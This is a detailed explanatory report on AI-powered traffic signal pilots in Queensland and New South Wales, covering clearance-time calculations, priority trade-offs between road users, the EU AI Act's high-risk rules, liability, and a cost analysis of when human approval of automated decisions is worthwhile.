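City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) places the pilot at the corner of Moreton Parade and Paper Avenue in the suburb of Petrie, beside a university campus. According to Information Age, the installation will cost about 170,000 Australian dollars, and the supplier is Swarco, an Austrian company whose system already runs in several European cities. The council told reporters that it could not discuss individual partners.

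iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* reports that four cameras and two lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, will go on the existing signal poles. A new controller will replace the old one, and the metal-detecting loops in the road will stay in use. The sensors will distinguish cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and the controller will then choose the order of the signals by itself.

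It will also control each movement separately instead of in fixed phases. In the 90-second cycle described earlier, the main street's two left turns share a 14-second phase. If only westbound drivers want to turn left, westbound traffic going straight still waits out those 14 seconds, even though it conflicts only with the eastbound left turn, which nobody is making. Separate control can give that traffic a green light immediately. Australian signals already respond to vehicles through the loops, so the gain over the existing system may be smaller than suggested by some accounts of the pilot, which compare it with lights that ignore traffic altogether.

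The council planned to install the system before the end of 2026. McKimm's *Australia’s First AI Traffic Light Trial Launches to Cut Red-Light Wait Times* gives September as the start, but other reports give only "later this year". By early December there appeared to be no published results or confirmation that the signals were running.

The trial at Petrie should last 12 months. According to the council's announcement, a second, more complex junction will follow only if the first succeeds. A spokesperson gave iTnews a timetable without that condition: more complex sites, then a business case for the whole city, with the pilot ending in early 2029. Nearby Brisbane's council plans to start with 37 junctions on two main roads, in a six-month pilot from early 2027, according to Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers*.

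Moreton Bay has not published a definition of success. McKimm reports that the evaluation will compare traffic flow, idling and emissions before and after the change. *Could AI control traffic lights*, from the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, links the trial to a university research project whose goals include fewer deaths and injuries. The pilot could improve flow, idling and emissions without making the roads safer. Because the site is beside a campus, the comparison also has to cover the same weeks of the academic year, or lighter traffic in the summer holidays could be mistaken for an improvement.

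The council chose the junction for its light traffic, according to WhichCar. A fault there can do less harm, but the trial can also show less about priority, because the controller can usually serve everyone within a few seconds and will rarely have to make one large group wait for another.

### Shorter all-red times

The announcement also covers a decision with much higher stakes. The council is reducing the time between conflicting signals "while maintaining safe margins", so that drivers spend less time waiting while every signal is red and the junction is empty.

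The time needed depends on the driver who is slightly too close to stop when the yellow appears. That driver has to cover the stopping distance, the width of the junction and the length of the vehicle before cross traffic starts. On a level road, at a speed of u metres per second, the earlier formulas for yellow and all-red add up to this total:

Clearance = t + u / 2a + (W + L) / u

Al-Khateeb's textbook *Intersection Design, Operation, Control* gives the same sum. If the signals change any sooner, a driver in a stretch of road called the dilemma zone can neither stop comfortably nor get across in time.

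On a road with a 60 km/h limit (16.7 metres per second), a driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 63 metres to stop. If the junction is 20 metres wide and the vehicle is 6 metres long, the clearance is (63 + 20 + 6) / 16.7, or 5.3 seconds, which an engineer would split into 3.8 seconds of yellow and 1.6 of all-red, rounding each up. Cutting half a second from the all-red creates a dilemma zone about 8 metres long. At a junction with four clearances in a 90-second cycle, making that cut in each one saves two seconds per cycle, or about 2 percent.

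Engineers can measure reaction times and braking, but they still have to choose which drivers to protect. Al-Khateeb gives 2.5 seconds as a typical reaction time, which would raise the clearance in the example to 6.8 seconds. The Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *All Red Clearance* compares two American methods. For an 80-foot junction with a 35 mph limit, the Institute of Transportation Engineers' method gives 1.6 seconds of all-red, while the Maryland State Highway Administration's gives 1.0.

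Slower road users need longer to clear the junction. A cyclist at 20 km/h who enters at the end of the yellow takes about 4 seconds to cross the 20 metres, and would be less than halfway across when a 1.6-second all-red ended. Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guideline for Yellow Change Interval and All Red Clearance* allows engineers to consider a longer all-red, up to a total of 6 seconds, where there is a separate bicycle lane.

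Controlling movements separately is a sound way to shorten some of these intervals. A phase-based signal usually has to allow for the slowest case in each phase. The *Traffic Signal Standard* (2023) from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, for example, defines the critical clearance distance as the longest among all the movements in a phase. With separate movements, each conflicting pair can have its own interval. If the paths of two streams cross 8 metres past the stop line, a late car clears that point in 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds if they cross at 16 metres.

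The drawback is that engineers have more figures to get right. Eight vehicle movements make 28 pairs, of which eight can safely run together. Each of the other 20 pairs needs two intervals, because the time depends on which movement goes first. That makes 40 figures to check, not counting pedestrians, compared with four in the phase-based plan.

The council's wording also leaves open who shortens the all-red, and when. Engineers might calculate a shorter interval once and fix it in the controller, which would keep the decision with people. Or the controller might end the all-red early whenever its sensors detect an empty junction. It would then decide many times an hour when it is safe to release cross traffic, and a camera that misses a cyclist could contribute to a death. The American rule against shortening an all-red would forbid this second arrangement.

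The announcement gives no figures for the new interval and does not identify who set the safe minimum. An engineer would normally start from guidance published by the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, whose *QGTM amendment register* lists new material on yellow and all-red times, and on intervals in controllers that handle groups of signals separately. Before the switch-on, the council could reasonably publish the old and new intervals for each pair of movements, and the name of the engineer who approved them.

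### Hold the Red

Queensland already has a system, Hold the Red, with the authority to lengthen the all-red interval but not to shorten it. It uses radar to track each vehicle from up to 150 metres before the stop line. If it predicts that a driver won't stop, it has the controller hold cross traffic on red for another two seconds, according to the Australasian College of Road Safety's *2019 3M-ACRS Diamond Road Safety Award Winner Announced* (2019).

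The same sensor errors have very different effects when a controller may shorten the interval:

| Sensor error | Hold the Red | A controller that may cut the all-red short |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a car that is entering late | The normal all-red applies | Cross traffic gets a green while the car is still in the junction |
| Registers a car that isn't there | Everyone waits two more seconds | The normal all-red applies |

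Hold the Red can therefore act without approval even if its predictions are fairly poor, because its worst error leaves the junction as safe as it was before. This holds only if the normal all-red is long enough by itself. If engineers shortened it because Hold the Red was there to extend it, missing a car would become dangerous.

The state installed the system at four junctions in south-east Queensland between August and October 2018. By 27 May 2019 it had activated 3,514 times, or about 14 times a day across the four sites. Each site had three or four activations a day, which together added around seven seconds of red light.

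A road safety research centre at Queensland University of Technology evaluated the trial and found that the system could reduce crashes caused by red-light running by 33.47 percent, according to the Queensland Government's *Road Safety Week gives the green light for Hold the Red* (2023). The greatest delay was 10 seconds per weekday and 8.5 seconds per weekend day, close to the delay expected from the number of activations.

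The crash figure is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. In the same statement, the transport minister describes the result as a reduction in "potential conflicts" between red-light runners and cross traffic, so the researchers probably estimated crashes from near misses. Four junctions have too few crashes for a direct test. One of the busiest, at Aspley, had 24 crashes of all kinds in five years, according to Aspley News' *Success of 'Hold the Red' Trial Prompts Expansion*. Nobody died from red-light running at the four sites in the first months, but this is also weak evidence, because crashes at signals killed 42 people in the whole state over five years.

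Even so, the case for expansion was good because the system places almost no burden on road users and the estimated benefit is large. In 2023 the government announced 15 more sites with a history of red-light running.

### One bus, twelve cars and six pedestrians

The controller also decides whose waiting counts most. The council says the new signals can give priority to buses or cyclists and can favour heavier traffic flows as these change through the day, but these aims can conflict.

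Suppose a bus with 40 passengers is waiting to turn from the side street into the main street. Twelve cars, carrying 15 people, are waiting on the main street, and six pedestrians want to cross it where the bus will turn. Only one group can go at a time. Including clearance, the bus needs 10 seconds, the cars 30 and the pedestrians 25. The bus has waited 5 seconds, the cars 40 and the pedestrians 50.

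| What the controller minimises | Best order | Further wait for the cars | Further wait for the bus | Further wait for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay to vehicles | Cars, bus, pedestrians | 0 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| Total delay to people | Bus, cars, pedestrians | 10 s | 0 s | 40 s |
| The longest wait by anyone | Pedestrians, cars, bus | 25 s | 55 s | 0 s |

Each order is the best of the six possible orders by its own measure. Counting vehicles delays each bus passenger by 30 seconds, because the bus counts the same as a car with one person in it. Counting people moves the bus to the front but leaves the pedestrians last, and there would have to be 13 of them for them to go ahead of the cars. If the controller minimises the longest wait, the pedestrians go first and nobody waits more than 65 seconds in all, but 40 people on the bus are delayed by almost a minute each.

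The best order also depends on how much weight each group's waiting gets. If each second of a pedestrian's wait counted slightly more than double, perhaps because pedestrians stand in the rain, the best order would be bus, pedestrians, cars. No one can determine the right weight by measuring traffic.

The result also depends on how many people are on the bus. If there are fewer than five, the cars should go first even when the controller counts people. Cameras that classify vehicles may not count passengers, so someone may have to enter an assumed number. If that number is 40, an empty bus late at night will get the same priority as a full one.

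### The Manly trial

The New South Wales transport department gave its signals at a junction by the ferry wharf in Manly, Sydney, a goal centred on pedestrians. When a ferry arrives, the number of people there can rise from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes, according to the NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer*. When the Walk signal was too short for the crowd, people kept stepping off the kerb during the flashing red that follows it.

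The trial began in August 2024, and the new timings went live in June 2025. Three thermal cameras measure how much of the waiting areas people occupy, without recording anyone's identity. de Kock, in *SCATS Research and Development*, a presentation by the department's research manager for signals, gives the initial settings:

| Share of the waiting area occupied | Length of the Walk signal |
|---|---|
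| Up to 8% | 6 s |
| 8 to 15% | 9 s |
| 15 to 27% | 12 s |
| Over 27% | 15 s |

In early results, the number of occasions when one or more people started to cross on the flashing red fell by 34 percent. This is encouraging, but the figure does not count people or injuries. The presentation gives no figures for the delay to drivers, though the settings limit it. The longest Walk adds nine seconds and is used only when the waiting area is fairly full.

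The government describes the trial as AI, but de Kock says AI-driven logic is planned for later trials. The decision at Manly comes from a table with four rows. This makes public scrutiny easier, because a resident who can't program could read the table and argue that the second threshold should be 12 percent instead of 15.

The table accounts for crowds but not for other signs of need. One person with a walking frame occupies little of the waiting area, so the signal gives that person six seconds, the same as a fit adult. A second site, near a high school in Parramatta, will add cameras that recognise vehicles and bicycles. The department will have to decide how much weight to give vehicles and bicycles relative to people on foot.

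### Who should choose the objective

Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, uses the Moreton Bay pilot to argue that cities should settle their public goals before they adopt the technology. He reasons that signals reward some kinds of travel over others. If cars always go first, more people keep driving, and if signals serve buses, cyclists and pedestrians better, the city may slowly come to depend less on cars. An AI signal can therefore become a "quiet urban planner". He suggests that goals vary by place, with safety ahead of speed near a school, priority for public transport on a busy bus route and more time for pedestrians in a shopping area. He also says councils should tell people what data the system collects, how they test it and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

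This is a good argument for leaving objectives to elected bodies. Residents can vote out a council that makes them wait, but not a supplier whose default settings do the same. Mirjalili compares the ideal AI signal to a fair referee, which supports his point because referees apply rules that other people wrote.

His practical safeguards are less complete. He wants human operators to be able to take control in an emergency, but the San Francisco blackout showed how quickly a large failure can overwhelm them. He also warns that an attacker might make traffic from two directions move at unsafe times, though conflict monitors prevented this in the Michigan study he cites.

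The main reply to Mirjalili is that traffic engineers have been making these choices for decades without a vote. In January 2018 Sydney's signals agency cut the longest cycle in part of the city centre from 110 seconds to 90. Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often* reports that pedestrians' waits fell by up to 40 percent on some streets, and that the results stayed unpublished until a campaigner obtained them through an information request. Sydney's Lord Mayor asked the state's roads minister to extend the shorter cycles to more streets. According to *Traffic signal operation in New South Wales*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the minister declined to comment. Neither the public nor the mayor had much say in a change that affected how long thousands of people waited.

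On this view, software could improve matters because someone has to write the priorities down as numbers before an optimiser can run. An engineer who sends the 12 cars ahead of the six pedestrians is valuing a second of a pedestrian's time at no more than about two seconds of a driver's, but may never have thought of it as a number. But a weight in a supplier's configuration file is no more public than an engineer's habit, so the council has to publish it. The council also has to check that the controller follows the published priorities, since controllers trained on one objective did worse when researchers scored them on another.

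A fixed set of priorities can also serve people badly when conditions change, and a council could not vote on every adjustment. At Manly, a Walk signal that suits a quiet morning is too short for the passengers of a full ferry. *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, describes a trial that would lengthen the state's usual five-second Walk according to how many people are waiting. In Auckland, some crossings cancel a request when the person who pressed the button has left, and hold the signal longer for groups of students.

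Flexibility makes it harder for people to tell whether the system is treating them fairly. Someone who waits 90 seconds on Monday and 30 on Tuesday can't easily know whether the system was responding to need or malfunctioning. In Cosmos' *AI-based traffic control gets the green light*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raises the underlying problem that a system like this may have to trade one person's journey time against another's.

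Flexible timing is compatible with political control if the elected body sets the goal and the limits, and the controller adjusts the timings within them. Suppose Moreton Bay's councillors decided that signals should minimise delay to people, but that no pedestrian should wait more than 60 seconds. In the example, the pedestrians have already waited 50 seconds, which leaves just enough time for the bus to go first, followed by the pedestrians and then the cars. Compared with minimising delay without the 60-second limit, the pedestrians would wait 30 seconds less and the people in the cars 25 seconds more. Total delay would rise by 195 person-seconds, an increase that councillors could debate in public before the pilot moves to a busier junction.

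## The European Union's AI Act and road traffic

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for some traffic AI in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI and sets much heavier duties for "high-risk" systems than for most others. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

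The high-risk classification depends on how much harm a failure could cause, and very little on whether the system acts alone or needs human approval. According to recital 55, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, a failure in sectors such as road traffic could endanger lives and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding an approval step.

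### What counts as a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition in July 2026. A component qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

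The supplier determines a system's intended purpose, and might be tempted to describe a safety system as an efficiency tool. Two new paragraphs of Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), address this. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience and similar functions is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

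Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". This fits traffic signals badly because, unlike a fire alarm in a data centre, a signal controller is necessary: the lights don't change without it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, so the Act's definition of a safety component should prevail. A supplier could still cite the recital to argue that its controller isn't covered.

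The European Commission's draft is inconsistent about whether AI can be a safety component if traffic can be managed without it. The draft counts AI that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as a safety component, while noting that managers could do without it. But it excludes a traffic analysis platform partly because traffic systems can function without the platform.

The draft also limits point 2 to road authorities and operators that a member state has identified as critical entities under a separate directive on resilience. Two neighbouring towns could therefore run identical software under different duties. The legal basis for this limit is open to dispute. The heading of point 2 is "Critical infrastructure", which the Act defines by reference to that directive, but the word "critical" appears in the list only before "digital infrastructure". Suppliers may not know which of their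 customers are critical entities, although a customer can require compliance in its contract without revealing its status.

The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, before the July amendments, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The introductory part, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

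Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment.

A program that converts detector records into a common format would probably qualify as procedural, unless it is part of a larger system that influences high-risk decisions. A system that profiles individuals cannot be exempt. Suppliers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies for an exemption, but they must document the assessment and register the system.

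### Four traffic systems

The table gives the probable classification of four systems, assuming that a critical entity uses them.

| What the AI does | Probable class | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes timing plans | Not high-risk, if fixed limits protect road users | Whether a bad plan could endanger anyone |
| Chooses phases live | High-risk under the Commission's draft | Whether the exclusion for optimisation applies |
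| Sets clearance times | High-risk | Whether a tool used only at the design stage counts |
| Detects pedestrians and extends their crossing time | High-risk if its purpose is safety | Whether its purpose is safety or convenience |

The draft excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes to traffic management. Google's Green Light is similar, because engineers enter its proposed timing plans by hand. But this reasoning is in tension with the rule that human involvement doesn't affect a system's class, because the engineer's involvement is all that prevents a proposal from directly changing the signals.

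A better reason for the exclusion is that a poor proposal causes nothing worse than delay if the controller enforces minimum greens and clearance times that the AI can't change. If the AI could cut a pedestrian's crossing time from 24 seconds to 19, its failure could endanger someone. The supplier could not then rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the draft denies that exemption to systems that make specific recommendations.

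The draft lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the light phases in real time as high-risk. Its second example is a networked controller that can give some road users priority, and it warns that a malfunction could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances or make collisions more likely. A conflict monitor greatly reduces the risk of collisions between crossing streams, and the draft tells suppliers to consider such backups.

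The supplier of a system like Surtrac could now argue that the system's sole purpose is to reduce delay and that other equipment prevents crashes. The best counterargument is that gridlock is also dangerous, because an ambulance could be trapped in a queue like the one that formed in Sim2Signal's test of short-range detectors. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a high-risk system but stresses that the new definition excludes performance optimisation.

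A controller doesn't have to learn from data to count as AI. The Omnibus lists AI types for the bodies that assess compliance, and the list includes systems based on search and optimisation, so Surtrac's scheduling method could qualify. A fixed timer would not, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The draft has no example of AI that sets clearance times, but the law's definition covers this use most clearly. An all-red period that is too short can cause a collision, and the conflict monitor would miss many such errors. Software that an engineer uses once, while designing the junction, is a harder case because point 2 refers to "management and operation".

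A pedestrian detection system sold to protect people who cross slowly has a safety purpose, so it meets the first condition. The draft would add a requirement, absent from the July definition, that a safety component protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a person on a crossing isn't infrastructure. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, but doesn't specify whether a driver who hits a pedestrian counts as a third party.

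If the supplier sells the same camera only to spare drivers unnecessary waits, it may fall outside the high-risk class. That would require the normal crossing time to be long enough for everyone to cross, even if the camera fails.

### Duties in the control room

Article 9 requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an operator leaving a signal plan for stadium events running all weekend. The supplier must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. It could require that every movement wait no more than 120 seconds in at least 99.9 percent of simulated cycles, then run the tests with both working and broken detectors.

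Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't set a numerical minimum. The instructions must state the system's accuracy. A traffic control room needs to know how many pedestrians a camera misses at night or in snow, and when the junction should switch to a backup plan, so a single average accuracy figure would be of little use.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. At 3,840 phase changes a day, one junction would produce about 700,000 entries in that time. The log should also include sensor faults, blocked choices and operators' interventions, since a list of green times alone would not explain most failures. Six months may be too short for a crash investigation or a lawsuit, so a careful authority would keep the records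 longer.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | In a traffic control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | A display flags a side street that has waited five minutes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes convincing proposals that are wrong |
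| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows whether a queue is measured or estimated |
| Disregard, override or reverse a decision | An operator rejects a plan or restores the previous one |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state | A stop control switches the junctions to a tested fixed plan |

Applying the last row to a junction requires care. A stop button that froze the lights in their current state could leave one street on red indefinitely, and one that switched off the signals across a district could cause chaos.

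Article 14 allows an AI controller to act and report without a person approving every decision, as long as staff can supervise and stop it effectively. The road authority, as the user, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who has to wake a manager before stopping the AI probably lacks that authority.

Suppliers of traffic systems normally check their own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems may need assessment by an independent body.

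### Which rules apply in December 2026

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to road authorities or their suppliers. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and duties concerning staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the high-risk requirements |
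| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III systems, including road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The original deadline for road traffic systems to comply was 2 August 2026. For now, an authority that uses AI must take steps to help its staff understand the technology, but it does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

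The 2030 deadline matters most for equipment already on the street. A system first sold before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design stays the same. The exemption also covers new units of an old model, so a city could buy an unchanged 2027 controller in 2029 and have until August 2030 to make it comply.

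Suppliers that want to prepare early have little detailed guidance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared. A supplier that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

### Engineers' responsibility in the United States

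The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in traffic signals. Federal regulations make the MUTCD the national standard for public roads, and the manual requires agencies to determine yellow and all-red times using engineering practices. Where it calls for engineering judgement, that judgement must come from an engineer or someone working under an engineer's supervision. States license professional engineers and can discipline them for negligent work.

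These rules apply equally to small towns and large cities, and they prohibit an unsafe all-red interval whether a spreadsheet or a neural network produced it. This is an advantage over the European classification, which can depend on a supplier's stated purpose and a city's legal status. But the manual sets no tests for how a learned controller should behave when its detectors fail, and an engineer's signature doesn't prove that anyone ran such tests.

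### Who is liable for a crash

Liability in the United States varies by state, but many states protect planning decisions that officials made with reasonable care. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), people injured in a crash in Buffalo argued that the junction's four-second clearance interval was too short. New York's highest court ruled for the city because its safety board had approved the interval after a study. The city could have been liable if it had adopted the plan without adequate study or a reasonable basis. The court also held that a city must keep reviewing a plan once it is in use.

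An agency that copied a clearance time from an AI without checking it would therefore have a much weaker defence than Buffalo did. An agency generally has less legal protection when it fails to repair a signal it knows is faulty than when it makes a design decision. If the supplier's equipment caused the crash, the injured person may also have a claim against the supplier.

The AI Act provides for fines but does not compensate crash victims. Claims against European road authorities depend on national law. In a 1986 case from North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the state's law could make an authority liable for a signal that wrongly showed green to conflicting traffic, even if no one had been negligent.

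The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims against suppliers easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. If a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court must presume the product defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements could therefore help an injured person win compensation. If the city entered an unsafe clearance time into equipment that was not defective, the claim would more naturally be against the city.

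### Too broad, too narrow or too easy to satisfy

The draft gives critics some reason to call the high-risk class too broad. The class includes a tool that translates between a control centre and drivers. A pedestrian detector that can only lengthen a crossing could also face the full set of duties, even though pedestrians would still have the normal, adequate crossing time if it failed. Heavy duties might discourage a city from buying a device that can only make the junction safer.

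Defenders can point out that high-risk status is not a ban, that Annex III is a closed list and that Article 6(3) provides exemptions. These replies are fair for a large supplier, but a small one still has to pay for the documentation. The final guidelines would be better if they gave more weight to the direction of a system's errors, which is what makes Hold the Red a low-risk device.

The stronger criticism is that the draft would let AI set clearance times in a town that is not a critical entity without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, even though a dangerous clearance time can kill someone there as easily as in a capital. Signal standards such as EN 12675 would still apply, which reduces the danger, but they were not written to test learned controllers.

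The high-risk rules also do little about whose waiting time counts most. The draft does not treat a component designed solely to prevent non-physical harm as a safety component. Even for high-risk traffic systems, the Act waives the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that it requires for many other public uses of AI. It is reasonable for a safety law not to decide whether buses go ahead of cars, provided an elected body makes that decision elsewhere.

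Oversight under Article 14 could also become a formality. An authority could train its operators about automation bias, install a stop control and still have nobody who notices a bad plan. Awareness of the bias is a weak remedy if even very experienced radiologists are prone to it. Green proposes that agencies first prove their oversight works, which is more than the Act requires.

The main reply is that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. A supplier must still manage risks and make the system robust, even if a person approves its decisions. This makes Article 14 more useful than a policy that treats human review as the only safeguard. It would be more convincing still if the forthcoming standards required suppliers and authorities to measure how many serious errors their operators catch.

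## Calculating how much authority to grant

The AI Act requires suppliers to manage risks, but a road authority still has to decide which of a system's decisions need a person's approval. For each type of decision, the authority can roughly calculate this from how often the system errs, how much harm an error does and how many of the errors a reviewer would catch.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this approach to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. They compared the expected value of each choice, which is its average result over many cases. The calculation uses how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. They noted that the method could also compare different modes of automation.

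### When approval is worth its cost

A simpler rule on the same principle can settle whether to require approval. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, C the cost of the error and d the probability that a reviewer catches it. Without review, the average loss per decision is p × C. With review it falls to p × (1 − d) × C, but the agency also pays for the reviewer's time and for the delay. Approval therefore pays when:

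p × d × C > cost of review + cost of delay

The figures in these three cases are illustrative.

| | Next green | Timing plan | Conflicting greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| Cost of an error (C) | $0.50 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Probability that a reviewer catches it (d) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average saving from approval | About 1 cent | $600 | Nothing |
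| Cost of review and delay | 11 cents | $150 | – |
| Best arrangement | Act and report | Act after approval | Fixed rule and independent monitor |

If an operator earning $40 an hour takes ten seconds to approve the next green, each approval costs about 11 cents. At the junction with 3,840 phase changes a day, approving every change would cost about $427 a day and save $48, even before counting the delay to drivers while the operator decides.

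For the timing plan, the $150 is an hour and a half of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, plus $60 for a week's delay to a plan that would save road users about $3,000 a year. Approval saves four times the $150.

These inputs are uncertain, so it helps to check how wrong they could be without changing the answer. Requiring approval for the next green light would be worth its cost only if an error cost more than $4.44, about nine times the assumed figure. Requiring approval for the timing plan would be worth its cost unless an error cost less than $5,000 or the engineer caught fewer than 15 percent of the bad plans.

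Conflicting greens need an independent monitor rather than human approval, because no person can react in time to prevent the loss. At a quieter junction with 2,000 changes a day, an error rate of one in a million changes produces one error every 500 days, at an average cost of $2,000 a day. A monitor that catches 999 errors in 1,000 cuts the average cost to $2 a day. In a city with 500 such junctions, conflicting greens would fall from one a day to one in about 1,000 days.

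Expected value treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million as equal to losing a dollar for certain, which may be the wrong way to treat the risk of a fatal crash. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria. A city might, for example, accept at most one uncaught conflict in ten years. One uncaught conflict in 1,000 days exceeds that limit, so the city would need to make the controller or the monitor nearly four times better, whatever the average loss.

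### Wrong rejections, vetoes and later checks

Reviewers also reject some good proposals, a loss the simple rule doesn't include. If the engineer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound timing plans, each worth $3,000, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 × $3,000, or about $143 per plan. This reduces the net benefit of approval from $450 to about $307. If the engineer rejected one sound plan in five, the loss would be $570 per plan. That exceeds the $450 benefit, so the agency would do better without the review.

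Approval can also be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. An engineer who catches 60 percent of bad plans lets 40 percent through, at an average loss of $400 per plan. If the agency can't accept that loss, it needs a better system or tighter limits as well as a reviewer.

A veto avoids the week's delay, but the operator catches fewer errors because they may not look at every plan. Suppose the operator examines 60 percent of the plans before they start. The chance of catching a bad plan drops from 0.6 to 0.36. At that rate, the veto saves $360 per plan and requires $54 of staff time, for a net benefit of $306, compared with $450 for approval. A veto becomes the better choice when a week's delay costs more than about $200, as it might for a plan that relieves a badly congested street.

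Correcting errors quickly can make approval unnecessary. Suppose a bad plan wastes $400 of people's time a week and nobody notices for 50 weeks, so the error costs $20,000. If a reliable check restores the old plan after four weeks, the error costs only $1,600. Approval would then save $48 but cost $150. Quick correction works for delay, which the agency can measure and stop, but not for a plan that might injure someone in its first week.

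### How many clean decisions a claim needs

The calculation is only as good as its error rate, and a supplier will often support a low one by pointing to a long run without failures. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent decisions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing such a run is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n when n is large

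After 300 decisions without an error, for example, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 1 percent, so the agency can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is below 0.1 percent.

| Claim | Clean decisions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Under one conflicting green in a million changes | 3 million | 15 days at 100 junctions with 2,000 changes a day each, or four years at one |
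| Serious errors in under 5% of timing plans | 60 | 30 weeks at two plans a week, roughly Boston's pace |
| Serious errors in under 1% of timing plans | 300 | Nearly three years at the same pace |
| A bad response to under 5% of citywide blackouts | 60 | 30 years, if there are two a year |

Evidence accumulates quickly for small, frequent decisions and slowly for rare, important ones, so an agency will often have the least evidence about the most important decisions. A single error in 3 million changes would also raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million. The agency would then need roughly 4.7 million changes in total, with no further error, to bring the limit back to 1 in a million.

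The claim that the monitor catches 999 faults in 1,000 also needs evidence. To support it, technicians would have to present 3,000 forbidden displays to monitors of that type, and the monitors would have to catch every one.

### Shared faults and changed conditions

The 3/n limit assumes that the decisions are independent and that future conditions will resemble those in the trial. Signals at 100 junctions often meet neither assumption, because they run the same software in the same weather.

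Suppose a fault in the software's calendar could affect every junction on the same day. For this fault, the 15-day trial counts as 15 observations, not 3 million. By the exact formula, the upper limit on its probability is 18 percent a day, so the trial can't rule out a citywide failure once a week.

Snow causes a similar problem. A June trial would provide no evidence about snowy days, and learned controllers can fail badly when conditions differ from those in training. Collecting 3 million changes in snow would take 15 snowy days at the 100 junctions, or about two winters in a city with seven or eight such days a year. A simulator could produce as many much sooner, but only for the kinds of snow its designers had modelled.

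Shared causes weaken the second line of defence as well. Suppose 1 percent of dangerous errors come from a wrong drawing that engineers used to set up both the controller and the monitor. The monitor misses all of those errors, and the average loss at the junction rises from $2 a day to about $22. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the drawing, so a more accurate monitor would hardly reduce that risk.

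A human reviewer can make the same errors as the software in the same way, for example when both rely on the same faulty forecast. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automatic alarm as two partly correlated sources of information. How well the pair performs depends heavily on how the person responds to the alarm, and the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best one for the pair. An agency should therefore measure d with the reviewer and the software working together, as they will on the job.

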